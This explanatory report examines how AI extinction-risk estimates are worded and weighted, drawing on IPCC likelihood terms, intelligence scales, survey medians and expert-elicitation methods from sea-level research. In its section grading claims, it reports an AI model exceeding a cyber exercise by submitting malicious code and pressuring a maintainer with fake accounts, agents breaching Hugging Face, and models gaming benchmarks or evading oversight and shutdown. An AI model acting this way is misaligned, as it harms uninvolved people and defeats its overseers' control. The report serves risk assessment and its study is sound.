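The Harvard survey measured how much an audience's estimates changed over one evening of argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 13-minute talk that advanced AI threatens everyone's survival. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event.

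The average estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment, assuming AI companies face little outside interference, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven bands and the median could only jump from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

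| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, which fits with the tiny changes among forecasters who had debated AI risk for weeks in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The figure for experts comes from only two people who lowered their estimates. After hearing counterarguments, people were also slightly more confident in their answers overall, going from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

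The survey can't show what caused the change. It had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of them are missing from the matched results. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper. It reports odds of 3,734 to 1 in favour of a real upward shift over pure chance, but those odds only rule out that people were equally likely to move up or down, and the shift could still reflect politeness rather than persuasion.

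Larger experiments have tested messages about AI risk on people who had not sought them out. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) examined the common worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and concern about present harms stayed high even after dramatic warnings.

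In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans repeatedly saw four messages from a pool of 18 and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last of six themes. The method only ranks messages against one another, so low-ranked ones might still motivate people. A ranking is enough for Trippenbach and colleagues' goal of mobilising the public in favour of regulation, but it can't show whether readers believed a message or understood how probable extinction was supposed to be.

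None of these experiments varied how an estimate of extinction risk was presented, and nobody seems to have published one that did. A simple experiment could show one result, such as the AI experts' median of 3%, to some readers as a percentage, to others as "1 in 33" and to others as "very unlikely". Another group would see it beside the superforecasters' 0.38%. The researchers would then ask all the readers what probability they thought the experts meant, how much they thought the experts agreed, and how much they trusted the experts. The Illinois study of the IPCC's terms used only 223 volunteers and paid them $10 each.

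## Can the IPCC's terms be used for AI extinction?

The IPCC's rules would probably not allow a likelihood term for AI extinction, even if the term matched a survey median, because there is little evidence and experts' estimates differ by many powers of ten. The IPCC's grades for evidence and agreement suit AI much better than its likelihood terms.

### The survey medians on the IPCC scale

The table gives the narrowest IPCC term that covers each group's median.

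| Group | Event | Median | Narrowest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | exceptionally unlikely (0–1%) |
| AI experts, 2022 | extinction by 2100 | 3% | extremely unlikely (0–5%) |
| AI authors, 2023 | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | extremely unlikely (0–5%) |
| AI authors, 2023 | the same, through inability to control AI | 10% | very unlikely (0–10%) |
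| AI safety leaders, 2026 | extinction by 2100 | 25% | unlikely (0–33%) |

Even the most worried group's median, 25%, counts as "unlikely" because it is below 33%. But few people would use that word for a one-in-four chance of everyone dying. The IPCC's terms describe only how probable an outcome is, so a 25% chance of rain gets the same label.

Because the ranges overlap, "unlikely" covers every median in the table. An author could call AI extinction unlikely without contradicting the typical member of any group, but readers would learn only that the probability is below a third. No term matches Hubinger's "more than 10%", because every range on the scale starts either at zero or at 33% or higher.

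The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", loses the most information. It covers both one in a million, roughly the 5th percentile of answers in the 2022 tournament, and 0.99%, which is 9,900 times higher. In a world of 8 billion people, the first figure amounts to 8,000 expected deaths and the second to 79 million, so a government would presumably want to know which one its advisers meant.

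A single term also fails when a group splits into two camps. By the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, no sceptic put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 2%, and no concerned participant put it below 2.4%. The median of all 22 forecasts fell between those figures, so it matched nobody's forecast. The IPCC's term for that median is "extremely unlikely", but at least half of the concerned group put the risk at 20% or more. A fair report would have to describe each camp separately.

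### A proposal to standardise, and the intelligence scales

In August 2024 a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's terms, especially in position papers and writing for the public. The post suggested that most people who dismiss AI risk are probably sincerely confused about what researchers are claiming, and that consistent terms would help them. It favored the IPCC's terms because they are already familiar and have survived decades of use in a controversial field.

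The IPCC's terms have been in use for a long time, but most readers in the 25-sample study still misread them. A later review of the proposal suggested putting the number in brackets after each term instead of in a table. The 25-sample study supports this, because more readers understood the terms when the numbers were in the text. The proposal also notes that AI researchers sometimes need more extreme terms than the IPCC has, and suggests that numbers might work better in those cases.

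A bigger weakness is that the proposal adopts the IPCC's likelihood terms but not its confidence levels. It also has no rule for when evidence is too weak to support a likelihood term.

Intelligence analysts also use fixed terms for probability. American agencies follow a 2015 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, and British ones use a scale called the Probability Yardstick.

| Survey median | US intelligence term | UK intelligence term |
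|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | none (the lowest range starts at 1%) | remote chance (0–5%) |
| 3% | almost no chance (1–5%) | remote chance (0–5%) |
| 10% | very unlikely (5–20%) | highly unlikely (10–20%) |
| 25% | unlikely (20–45%) | unlikely (25–35%) |

These scales describe the safety leaders' 25% more precisely than the IPCC's does, because their "unlikely" has a lower limit as well as an upper one. They are less precise for low probabilities, where the British scale has the same term for the superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates. The British ranges also have gaps between them, so no term covers an estimate of 7%. Some of the terms could badly mislead outsiders. British analysts use "realistic possibility" for 40% to just under 50%, so an analyst who applied it to AI extinction would be claiming a higher probability than the median of any group in the surveys.

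The American directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, whereas the IPCC does so routinely. The American rule seems safer for statements about AI extinction, because one reader could take "extremely unlikely (low confidence)" to mean that extinction won't happen and another that it might well happen.

### What terms below 1% would need

A finer scale could have one term for each power of ten, much like the scale European medicine leaflets use for side effects. A "rare" side effect affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 users, and a "very rare" one affects fewer than 1 in 10,000. Extinction forecasters have no cases to count, as drug companies do, so they would have to show on other questions that they can tell such small probabilities apart.

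Testing whether very low probability forecasts are accurate would take thousands of questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events and none of them happens. Her forecasts may have been too high, but even if they were exactly right, there was a 37% chance that none of the events would happen. With about 3,000 such forecasts, that chance would fall to 5%.

Estimates would also have to stay in roughly the same band when the question is asked in a different format. When the Forecasting Research Institute switched members of the public from percentages to odds with a list of examples, their median estimate of the risk of AI extinction fell by a factor of 600,000, or nearly six bands. Readers would have to distinguish the new terms too, but in the Illinois study the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same value. For now, expressing the risk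 as chances in a million is better than introducing new adjectives.

### Grading three claims about AI

The IPCC's grades for evidence and agreement are more useful, because authors can apply them to claims that have no probability. An IPCC author might grade extinction and two narrower claims like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | What the author could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI models sometimes deceive people in tests | robust | high | very high confidence, or a plain statement of fact |
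| Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment | limited | high, among the few who have seen the evidence | low or medium confidence |
| AI will cause human extinction by 2100 | limited | low | the two grades only |

**Deception in tests.** In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Its actions included submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty".

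The same summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio describes this breach as "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals". The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts. Evidence from different developers and evaluators counts as robust under the IPCC's rules.

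The claim needs no likelihood term because it is about something that has already happened. The rate was nine runs out of 43, or 21%, but it comes from one task, with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. The cause of the behaviour is less certain than the behaviour itself, so an IPCC author would grade the two separately. The UN panel's default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, but its graver concern is that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

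The evidence on the size of AI extinction risk is mainly theoretical arguments, historical analogies, the behaviour of present models and surveys of expert opinion. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", and thinks even that is generous. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to seize control, and that good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game them.

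The IPCC counts expert judgement as evidence, so thousands of survey answers could arguably be graded "medium". But many respondents were weighing the same few arguments, so their answers are more like several studies that share one climate model than like independent lines of evidence. The higher grade would also change little, because authors following the guidance would still publish only the grades when a process is poorly known.

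Authors can say more about some parts of the argument. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups' median forecast was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. "Likely" would suit both medians, although a proper assessment would need more than 22 people. The groups disagree about what such systems would do to humanity, and that part of the argument would get only grades.

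If writers on AI give no likelihood and report only "limited evidence, low agreement," readers may conclude that there is no danger. Writers could avoid this by presenting survey estimates the way the IPCC presented its worst case for sea level in 2021, as low-confidence figures beside a storyline describing how the outcome could happen. But researchers agree less about the steps that would lead to AI extinction than about how ice cliffs might collapse and raise sea level.

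### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The remaining claim in the table, about Anthropic's own models, comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" previously, but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating. This claim is much easier to assess because it covers existing models over a short period and harms that could fall well short of extinction.

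In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low. But they separately judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

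In IPCC terms, these judgements are a likelihood and a confidence level. Under a strict reading of the IPCC guidance, METR could not have published the likelihood, because its confidence was not high. Publishing both was more useful. Readers who learned only that METR agreed with "low" might feel reassured, while those who learned only that the report was inadequate might assume that METR thought the risk was high. The two judgements are also short enough to fit in a headline, such as "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

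Neither label explains why the risk was low. METR credited the models' limited capabilities more than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so the finding may become less reassuring as models improve. The IPCC would put such a reason in the finding's traceable account, but outsiders cannot fully check that account in this case. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples Anthropic had left out of the public version.

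METR's agreement also adds less evidence than it might seem to, because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, call their review "relatively lightweight". The table therefore combines high agreement with limited evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

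METR had much more access for its next review, of the risks from AI systems automating research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers who saw only the label "low" would not learn that the threshold might have been crossed.

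The difference between a forecast and confidence in it also matters to engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun tomorrow and whose predictions of sun have been right 19 times out of 20. That 95% describes the forecasting process. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, and Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put a number on confidence even for a small part of a safety case.

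They also describe a choice between a strong claim made with less confidence and a weaker claim made with more. The IPCC's overlapping ranges allow the same choice. An author could be more confident that AI extinction is "unlikely" than that it is "exceptionally unlikely", because "unlikely" covers any probability below 33%, while "exceptionally unlikely" covers only those below 1%.

### How international assessments word the risk

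The International AI Safety Report and a UN panel now assess AI research for governments, somewhat as the IPCC does for climate. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the report, states that loss of control could occur if AI systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, and that experts' views on how likely this is "vary widely". An IPCC author would call this low agreement. But "vary widely" could describe a range from 1% to 20% or from one in a million to near certainty. Authors could use the surveys to be more specific.

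The same report also leaves open how fast AI will progress. In the passage that Computer Weekly quotes, AI capabilities could level off, slow down, keep improving steadily or accelerate dramatically. This may be honest, but it covers nearly every possibility and doesn't help a minister decide which one to plan for.

The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The brief separates what the breach showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. This approach is close to the IPCC's treatment of deep uncertainty, and it guards against reading a missing probability as zero.

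Some of the panel's other language is harder to interpret. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that science "cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Someone could agree with that whether they put the risk at one in a million or at 90%.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also has a reason to describe risks before the evidence is strong. Its *Preliminary Report* warns that governments that wait for clear evidence may lose their chance to act. If the panel followed the IPCC's rules, it might be unable to use a likelihood term for AI extinction until it was too late to affect a decision. The panel can choose its own labels because the UN does not review or approve its findings, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries. Its next annual report is due in time for a meeting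 of governments in May 2027.

### Do fixed words lend borrowed authority?

Readers may associate "extremely unlikely" with the IPCC's large author teams, published evidence and rounds of review. If a writer applies the same phrase to the median of about 30 forecasters, readers may give that median some of the same authority. The phrase would also imply too much precision. The 95% interval for the group's median runs from 0.49% to 10%, so recruiting a few different forecasters could have changed the label to "exceptionally unlikely" or "very unlikely".

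Defenders of fixed terms can reply that people already describe AI risk in undefined words, which also carry authority. *The Problem*, by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes AI companies as building technology that is "likely to cause human extinction". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes a lecture in which Christiano called an AI catastrophe "credible and plausible enough" to prepare for, whether its probability is 5%, 50% or 90%.

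Defining "likely" would at least let readers see how far apart these writers are and ask why. On the IPCC's scale, the word means at least 66%, far above the safety leaders' median of 25%. Part of that gap may arise because the institute's writers have in mind, without saying so, a world in which companies build superintelligent AI with roughly today's methods.

Definitions also make it possible to check an argument. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on LessWrong, breaks one of Anthropic's safety arguments into four steps. A harmful model would likely make several attempts, many of them would likely happen where Anthropic is monitoring, Anthropic would likely detect at least one, and it would then likely prevent the harm. Anthropic concludes that it is "likely" to prevent the harm. But if each step had a probability of 66%, the lowest that the IPCC calls "likely", all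 four would hold only 19% of the time. For the conclusion to be "likely" by the IPCC's definition, each step would need a probability of just over 90%.

Anthropic may well mean something stronger by "likely", but a reader can't do the calculation without knowing what it means. Barrett and colleagues found the same problem in a seven-part fragment of a safety case, where 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part.

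Fixed terms are therefore better than undefined ones, but for survey results a plain number is better still. "The median AI expert in a 2022 tournament said 3%" is shorter than an explanation of "extremely unlikely", and it makes clear whose judgement it is. A fixed term is worth using when a group of authors has weighed the evidence and reached a shared judgement, but no assessment body seems to have done that for AI extinction.

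## How does climate science weight experts by their performance?

The best-known way to weight experts by performance is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Experts answer seed questions, to which the analyst already knows the answers but they don't. Experts whose stated ranges fit the true answers get more weight in the final forecast. Climate scientists have used the method mainly to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level, a contribution that the IPCC's 2007 range only partly included. Tests on dozens of panels suggest that the method is good at identifying experts whose ranges are much too narrow. Its ranking of the remaining experts depends more on luck, and nobody has been able to test it on forecasts for the distant future.

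### The calibration score

For each question, an expert gives three numbers: her 5th percentile, her median and her 95th percentile. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. For one seed question, ice-sheet experts estimated how much mass per square metre Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10. The target questions, such as how much Greenland will add to sea level by 2100, take the same form.

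The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the two middle ones and 5% in the highest. The analyst measures how far her record departs from this pattern with the statistic

2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of seed questions, *s*ᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share that should have (an empty interval adds nothing). For a perfectly calibrated expert answering unrelated questions, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value of that test, meaning the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Here are four invented experts who each answered 20 seed questions:

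| Expert | True answers in each interval | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Emil | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| Farah | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| Gus | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

The true values fell between Dora's percentiles exactly as often as she said they would. Emil's ranges were too wide, since they always contained the true value. Farah should have missed about twice and missed six times, but a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly about one time in ten. Gus missed ten times, and his score is about 1/750 of Farah's.

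The score depends only on which interval each true answer falls in. If Dora's median is 50 and her 95th percentile is 100, she gets the same credit whether the truth is 51 or 99. So the score measures whether experts know how uncertain they are, and doesn't directly reward a best guess close to the truth.

A p-value is an odd choice of score because it measures how strong the evidence is that an expert is badly calibrated, not how bad her calibration is. An expert whose answers fall evenly into the four intervals scores 0.0001 on 20 questions but 0.25 on four, although she is equally overconfident in both cases. Luck also strongly affects the scores of good experts. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so in about half of all pairs of such experts, one will score at least twice as high as the other by chance, and in about a tenth,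 at least ten times as high.

### The information score and the weight

Emil could make his ranges very wide and still do fairly well on calibration, so the classical model also scores how narrow the ranges are. For each question, the analyst takes the span from the lowest to the highest value among the experts' answers and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The expert's information score is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ is the fraction of the extended span that interval *i* covers. Spreading probability evenly over the extended span scores zero. If that span runs from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and narrowing them to 40, 50 and 60 raises the score to 1.15.

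Each expert's weight is their calibration score times their average information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst scales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' probability distributions, producing a weighted linear pool.

A badly calibrated expert gets little weight, even if their answers are precise. If Gus averages 1.15 for information and Farah 0.55, the product of her calibration and information scores is still about 360 times his. With a calibration cut-off of 0.01, a common choice, he gets no weight.

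The cut-off also discourages gaming, because it makes the rule proper, like the Brier score, as long as there are enough seed questions. But the theory doesn't determine where the cut-off should be. Analysts can use a conventional threshold, or drop the lowest scorers one by one and keep whichever pool scores best on the seed questions.

### The 2013 ice-sheet study

In 2010 the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and the risk analyst Willy Aspinall invited 26 leading experts to forecast how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level. Fourteen answered, and 13 of them answered again in 2012. *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013) used the second round to derive a median contribution of 29 cm between 2010 and 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. It concluded that a total rise of more than a metre was a conceivable risk.

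The study had only four seed questions, and Bamber and Aspinall acknowledged that more would have been better. With four questions, the best possible calibration score is 0.84. An expert with half of the true answers outside her 90% ranges could still score 0.25, so the test could barely distinguish her from a perfectly scoring expert.

Weighting made a large difference to the answer on whether the recent loss of ice from Greenland and West Antarctica reflected a long-term trend or natural fluctuation. The panel gave a long-term trend a probability of about 60% in both rounds with equal weights, but 34% in 2010 and 50% in 2012 with performance weights. Bamber and Aspinall took this to mean that the experts were very uncertain. The performance-weighted answer probably also changed more between rounds because it depended on fewer people.

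### The dispute over what the panel believed

De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, objected that the 84 cm figure depended heavily on choices the experts had not made. Bamber and Aspinall wanted the total rise over the century, but they had asked the experts for the yearly rate of rise from each ice sheet in 2100. To convert these rates into a total, they fitted a curve to each set of three percentiles, assumed how strongly the ice sheets' contributions were correlated, and assumed that the rate would increase linearly from 2010. The curve also needed a lowest possible value, which they had not asked the experts to estimate. When de Vries and van de Wal varied that value, the 95th percentile ranged from about 70 to 120 cm.

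De Vries and van de Wal also thought the weighted average hid how much the experts disagreed. The high estimates for Antarctica came from a few people who happened to have large weights. They proposed treating all experts equally and showing the spread of opinion at each percentile. Their median for the century was slightly higher, at 35 cm, but their 95th percentile was only 53 cm. The middle half of the experts' estimates for that percentile ranged from 38 to 77 cm.

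In *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) corrected de Vries and van de Wal's mistaken belief that the weights used experts' ratings of their own expertise. They also argued that the critics' alternative amounted to averaging the experts' percentiles, which can produce a range that none of the experts believes. For example, if one expert's 90% range is 10 to 20 cm and another's is 80 to 90 cm, the averaged range is 45 to 55 cm. Averaging their probability distributions would keep both possibilities open. Forecasts made by averaging percentiles failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level in 18 of 33 earlier panels.

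In *Response to commentary*, De Vries and van de Wal (2016) accepted that "consensus distribution" was a poor name for their method. But they pointed out that only five of the 13 experts had more than negligible weight, a small group to present as expert opinion. They also could not reproduce the weighted or equally weighted averages from the published tables.

The reply is more convincing on how to combine percentiles, but the critics are more convincing on the later steps, because testing the experts doesn't validate a curve the analysts chose. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke accepted that other curves were possible, but said little about the mismatch between the question asked and the question answered.

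### The 2019 ice-sheet study

The next study fixed several of these problems. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, brought 22 experts to two-day workshops in Washington and near London. Michael Oppenheimer had called for such surveys after the 2007 report. This time the experts answered 16 seed questions, and they forecast the accumulated effect of snowfall, melting and ice flow on each ice sheet by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They made separate forecasts for 2°C and 5°C of warming by 2100.

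The researchers also asked the experts how the processes were linked instead of assuming the correlations. For example, if ice flow from Greenland exceeds an expert's 95th percentile, how likely is melting there to exceed the expert's 95th percentile for melting? The answer would be 5% if the two were unrelated and higher if the same heat drives both. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

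Experts discussed the questions together but answered alone, which took six to eight hours. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding", and some experts still misunderstood what they were estimating. The researchers dropped two for that reason. Another four had counted all the ice flowing into the sea, including ice that already displaces water and so doesn't raise sea level. One of the four was weighted heavily, and the researchers had to correct that person's answers with an ice-sheet model.

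Calibration scores for the remaining 20 experts spanned seven powers of ten. Eight experts passed the cut-off of 0.01. The table lists those eight and two of the twelve who failed, identified by the numbers Bamber and colleagues used to keep scores anonymous.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.28 | 11% |
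| 12 | 0.09 | 1.68 | 9% |
| 27 | 0.09 | 1.51 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.09 | 1.41 | 7% |
| 24 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 4% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 1.68 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.000007 | 2.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.00000001 | 1.99 | 0 |

Expert 1 gave the most precise answers on the seed questions but got no weight, while Experts 3 and 14 together got 58% of the weight. The weights are about as concentrated as if five of the 20 experts had equal votes and the rest had none, so the complaint about the 2013 panel's small effective size applies here too.

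With 5°C of warming, the pooled forecast for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 had a median of 51 cm and a 95th percentile of 178 cm, compared with 26 cm and 81 cm under 2°C. After adding the expansion of warmer seawater and other sources, the 90% range for total sea-level rise under 5°C was 62 to 238 cm. The experts had become less certain since 2012, and Bamber and colleagues attributed this partly to research that had revealed new ways for the ice to collapse.

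The supplement shows how much the weighting affected the estimates for 2100 in the 5°C scenario. These estimates exclude the roughly 8 cm that the researchers later added for ice loss continuing at its 2000–2010 rate.

| Experts in the pool | Weights | Links between processes | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 20 | equal | ignored | 81 cm | 177 cm |
| the best two | performance | ignored | 51 cm | 130 cm |
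| the eight who passed | equal | included | 46 cm | 179 cm |
| the eight who passed | performance | included | 43 cm | 170 cm |

Among the eight who passed, performance weights changed the median by 3 cm. Going from all 20 experts to the best two changed it by 30 cm. So most of the method's effect seems to come from excluding experts, and very little from ranking the rest. The excluded experts tended to expect more sea-level rise, so leaving them out lowered the forecast. Performance weighting also nearly halved the average forecast in a pilot study with nine experts.

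The result doesn't seem to depend on any one expert or seed question, since removing one barely changed the pool's scores. Two separate workshops with different people also produced similar medians (44 cm for the American panel and 42 cm for the European one), but this confirmation is weaker because only two of the European experts had passed the cut-off.

### What the IPCC did with the results

The IPCC has treated these studies as low-confidence evidence. Its 2013 report put the ice sheets' likely contribution to sea level rise by 2100 at 6 to 35 cm if emissions stay very high. When Bamber and colleagues adjusted their 2019 results to match that scenario, the top of their likely range was 94 cm, almost three times as high.

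Clark et al. (2015), who had worked on the 2013 report's sea-level chapter, returned to the question after the first ice-sheet study appeared. They wrote that it was still not possible to give reliable numbers outside the likely range, and that they had "low confidence in conclusions based on" expert elicitation.

In 2021 the IPCC showed the results of structured expert judgement in a separate, lightly shaded category because it had low confidence in them. It gave projections that include collapsing ice cliffs the same shading for the same reason. The expert judgements were still part of the evidence for the IPCC's warning about two metres of sea-level rise. The experts had provided a full probability distribution, which the IPCC reported without endorsing the probabilities.

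Supporters of the classical model think this is backwards. *Iceman cometh*, an article in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute where Cooke works, calls the IPCC's method of judging uncertainty "BOGSAT", for a bunch of guys or gals sitting around a table. They are right that the IPCC doesn't test its authors on seed questions before they agree on a "likely" range.

Still, low confidence seems right for the top of the distribution, the part planners care about most. With 16 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect fewer than one true answer above her 95th percentile, which is too few to tell whether her stated 95th percentile is really her 90th or her 99th.

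### Does weighting work on new questions?

Performance weighting looks better than it is when tested on the seed questions, because the analyst uses the same questions to set the weights and to judge the pool. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen ran a stricter test, leaving out one seed question at a time, calculating the weights from the others, and checking the pool's forecast against the answer to the omitted question. Across 14 studies, performance weighting did not clearly beat equal weighting.

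Leaving out one question at a time is slightly unfair to the method, though. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her score, so the pool relies on her most for the question she missed. Later tests held back several questions at once. Eggstaff and colleagues split the seed questions of 62 studies in every possible way, setting weights on one part and testing them on the other, and performance weighting did better overall. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke count this study among the "independent appraisals" in their reply, but one of Eggstaff's two colleagues, Thomas Mazzuchi, has also published on the method with Cooke.

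Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a similar test in 2017 on 33 studies completed after 2006. They used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights, then scored the pools on the rest by multiplying calibration by information. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with only about a one in a thousand chance of occurring if the two methods were equally good. A study traditionally has about ten seed questions, so each test used only about two, but averaging over all the possible splits partly makes up for the small number.

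These tests resolve Clemen's main worry. They don't show what kind of improvement the weighting brings, because an increase in either of two scores can raise their product.

Performance weighting seems to improve calibration only slightly over equal weighting. A pool of everyone's distributions is wide, so it usually contains the true value about as often as it should. In the 2019 ice-sheet study, the equal-weight pool of all 20 experts scored 0.13 for calibration and the performance-weighted pool scored 0.63. Both would pass the test comfortably, and a difference of that size could easily be luck. Twelve of the 20 experts had failed individually, so pooling alone had already removed most of the overconfidence.

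**The larger gain is narrower ranges.** Bamber and colleagues estimate that the 90% ranges from an equally weighted pool are typically very roughly twice as wide as those from a pool with the best-scoring cut-off. If the experts' skill on the seed questions carries over to the real questions, a planner gets a more useful forecast with about the same calibration.

Performance weighting also seems to bring the pool's median closer to the truth, though the scores do not directly reward this. In an early version of their analysis, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that the median of an equally weighted pool was 29% better than the average of the experts' medians, and the median of a performance-weighted pool was 43% better. If these figures are reductions in error, weighting cut the error that remained after equal pooling by about a fifth. Most of the improvement came from asking experts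 for ranges and pooling them properly, which needs no seed questions.

The same team tested whether some experts are really better than others, using data from 530 experts and 580 seed questions (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*). Under their "random expert hypothesis", differences in performance come from passing influences, such as a lucky guess or a bad day, so an expert who does well on one set of questions has no advantage on the next. If this were true, shuffling the answers among the experts in each panel shouldn't affect how much their scores differ. The team shuffled the answers repeatedly to create artificial experts and found that the real experts' scores differed by much more, so luck can't be the whole explanation.

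This is consistent with luck playing a large part in the best experts' scores. Bad luck does not explain a score of 0.00000001, and an expert who scored that low will probably give ranges that are too narrow again. The difference between 0.09 and 0.40 may be due only to luck. The evidence therefore supports ignoring the worst performers more strongly than it supports giving expert 14 ten times the weight of expert 6.

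### From seed questions to the year 2100

The questions held back in all of these tests were seed questions, with answers that someone could look up. The tests show that an expert who judges her uncertainty well about some glacier measurements will tend to do so about others, but they can't show that she will do so about the collapse of an ice sheet over the next three centuries.

*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (2018) objects that calibrating experts against known data is difficult when the phenomenon has never been observed and its causes are poorly understood. It also cites Le Cozannet and colleagues, who argue that what experts know about future sea level is compatible with too many probability distributions to single one out.

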